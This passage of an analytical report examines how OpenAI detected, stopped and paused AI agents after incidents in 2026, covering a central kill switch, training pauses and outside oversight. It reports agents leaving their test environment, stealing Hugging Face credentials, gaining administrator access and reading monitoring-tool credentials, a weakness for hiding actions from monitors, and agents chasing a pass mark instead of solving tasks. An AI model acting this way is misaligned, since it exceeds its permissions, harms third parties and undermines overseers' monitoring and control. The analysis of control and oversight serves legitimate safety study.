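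So OpenAI had greatly improved the sensing part of its control loop since July, but it still could not rely on the last step. In November it announced Control Room, a system for stopping jobs centrally. According to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială*, the software that runs a model must keep checking that the model's job still has permission to run. When a researcher or an automatic monitor withdraws permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every model that depends on it stops too.

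The July timeline gives some idea of whether this is fast enough. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents first got secret data out of a Hugging Face machine. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, Hugging Face credentials were on the message board, where the other agents could use them.

| Response | Time until OpenAI stops the agents | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| As in July | 8 days 13 hours | No |
| As on 20 September | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes | No |
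| As on 20 September, but with a 35-second stop | Under 19 minutes | Yes, by about 7 minutes |

Seven minutes is a short time, and the last row assumes that the monitor would detect a theft as quickly as it detected a conversation with a chatbot. If all 1,200 agents kept working for 35 seconds, they would do as much between them as one agent does in nearly 12 hours, and Control Room can't undo what agents have already done.

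### Stopping the training programme

OpenAI had far more control over its programme than over the agents. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It also paused other training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

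The second pause covered training, testing and any use of tools by the most capable models. OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model that had contacted the chatbot, and to start a new run instead. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It could not have chosen to accept these without some control over its own programme.

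But control of the programme depended on knowing what the agents were doing. From 11 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped all of them but did not know that it should. Its ability to stop them was also less secure than it looked, because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and read credentials for its security-monitoring tool. The report does not suggest that they could have prevented a shutdown, but agents that can tamper with the monitoring can also undermine control at the higher level.

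It was also unclear who should decide whether to pause or end an activity when models misbehaved. OpenAI promised in August to clarify this, among other improvements.

The decision to restart is harder to judge from outside. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI both set that condition and judged whether it had met it. It used teams of agents to attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it.

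METR and Redwood had found more weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

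In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, study its models and monitoring from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the access the groups will get and the reports they will write, but mentions no power to stop a run. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is oversight rather than control. It should still improve on the summer, when OpenAI limited the outside investigation to one week of the agents' activity.

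### Whether a pause slows the technology

In September Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed him. But competitors can't easily agree to slow down together, and TechSpot reports that the call has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

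OpenAI therefore paused alone. If the frontier means the most capable AI that anyone has built, and rivals carry on at the same speed, then:

delay to the frontier = the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter

Suppose OpenAI was 21 days ahead of its nearest rival. A 14-day pause would delay the frontier by 14 days and cut the lead to 7. A second pause, of 11 days, would delay the frontier by only 7 more, because the rival would then overtake OpenAI. Repeated pauses could not delay the frontier by more than 21 days in total unless OpenAI rebuilt its lead between them. If the original lead were one week, the two pauses together would delay the frontier by a week.

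Nobody outside the companies knows how large the lead was, and OpenAI paused only part of its work, so the real delay may have been very small. A company that pauses has a great deal of control over its own pace, but it can delay the technology by a few weeks at best.

The arithmetic leaves out how others would respond to a pause. A pause might persuade rivals to check their own systems, or make it easier for a government to demand the same of everyone. It might also encourage a rival to hurry. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

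This is a harder problem than CFCs were. DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs was due to end about a quarter of the world's production, at least until competitors expanded. In AI, one company that keeps going can advance the frontier by itself. The Montreal Protocol bound nearly every government to a phase-out timetable, but according to Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman who supports a bill to create independent oversight, American AI companies do not even have to report incidents.

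California is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, citing at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and says that all the large developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one of them. This is a weak defence against the charge of carelessness, but a fair point about the pace of development. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations, and a court order against OpenAI would not slow Anthropic down.

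### Learning from accidents

OpenAI presents such failures as part of learning to use a new technology. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff found failures that earlier tests had missed when they began using a model built for long tasks. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release models in steps and be ready to pause or reverse a release.

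This view has much in its favour. A manager in an Indian mill did not need to predict every fault to control the quality of cloth, and Collingridge advised people who develop new technologies to expect mistakes and make them easy to correct. OpenAI did learn from what happened in July, since its next alarm took minutes instead of days. The harm was also limited. Hugging Face lost private code and had to replace its credentials, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data and calls the episode a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*).

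However, the repairs have worked poorly so far. Agents got past the July repair within two days. A model found another gap in September, after a summer of further work, and the company's own agents found more during the second pause. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* said it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do."

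A more serious worry is that learning from accidents works only while the accidents are small enough to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability–control gap":

gap = what AI systems can do − society's ability to understand, monitor and stop them

They admit that nobody has units for measuring either side, and that a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary. They are concerned with whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work.

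Time is one thing we can measure. Suppose agents would need 12 hours to do damage that nobody could repair, and a company needs 3 hours to notice and stop them. Each year the company halves its response time, but agents get three times as fast:

| Year | Time agents need | Time the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 | 4 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 2 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
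| 3 | 27 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 4 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |

The company improves every year and has a perfect record until its fourth year. Anyone who judged it by that record would expect the fourth year to go well too.

These figures are invented, and the company would keep its margin indefinitely if it cut its response time by two-thirds a year. OpenAI improved much faster than that between July and September, though from a very low starting point. The events of 2026 support trial and error for mistakes like those made so far. They provide little evidence about an attack on a hospital or a power grid, where the first mistake might do serious harm. A company would need to show beforehand that its alarms and shutdowns worked in such a case.

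### Applying the four tests

OpenAI contributed to the break-in by setting its agents very hard tasks, reducing their safeguards and leaving much of their activity unmonitored. Hugging Face ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's pauses clearly affected its own training, but their effect on the pace of the technology's development is unknown.

The obvious reliability goal was to keep the agents inside the test environment, and they left it repeatedly. California's 80 incidents and the 100 organisations that OpenAI informed do not give a failure rate, because neither figure comes with the number of tests and training runs. If there were a million tests and runs, agents may have stayed within their limits more than 99.9% of the time. As with the Patriot batteries, that record could be excellent or unacceptable, depending on the maximum failure rate allowed, which somebody should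 have set beforehand.

Correction took more than a week in July and less than three hours in September. Neither correction came soon enough to prevent the unauthorised contact, though the September contact was with a chatbot and did little harm. It is too early to know whether the latest repairs will last longer than the earlier one that failed in two days.

OpenAI was much better at changing its own aims than at directing its agents. It stopped profitable work, abandoned one model and shelved another. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that it is rewriting its main safety rules. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the agents could solve the tasks, but hundreds of them worked on getting a pass mark instead.
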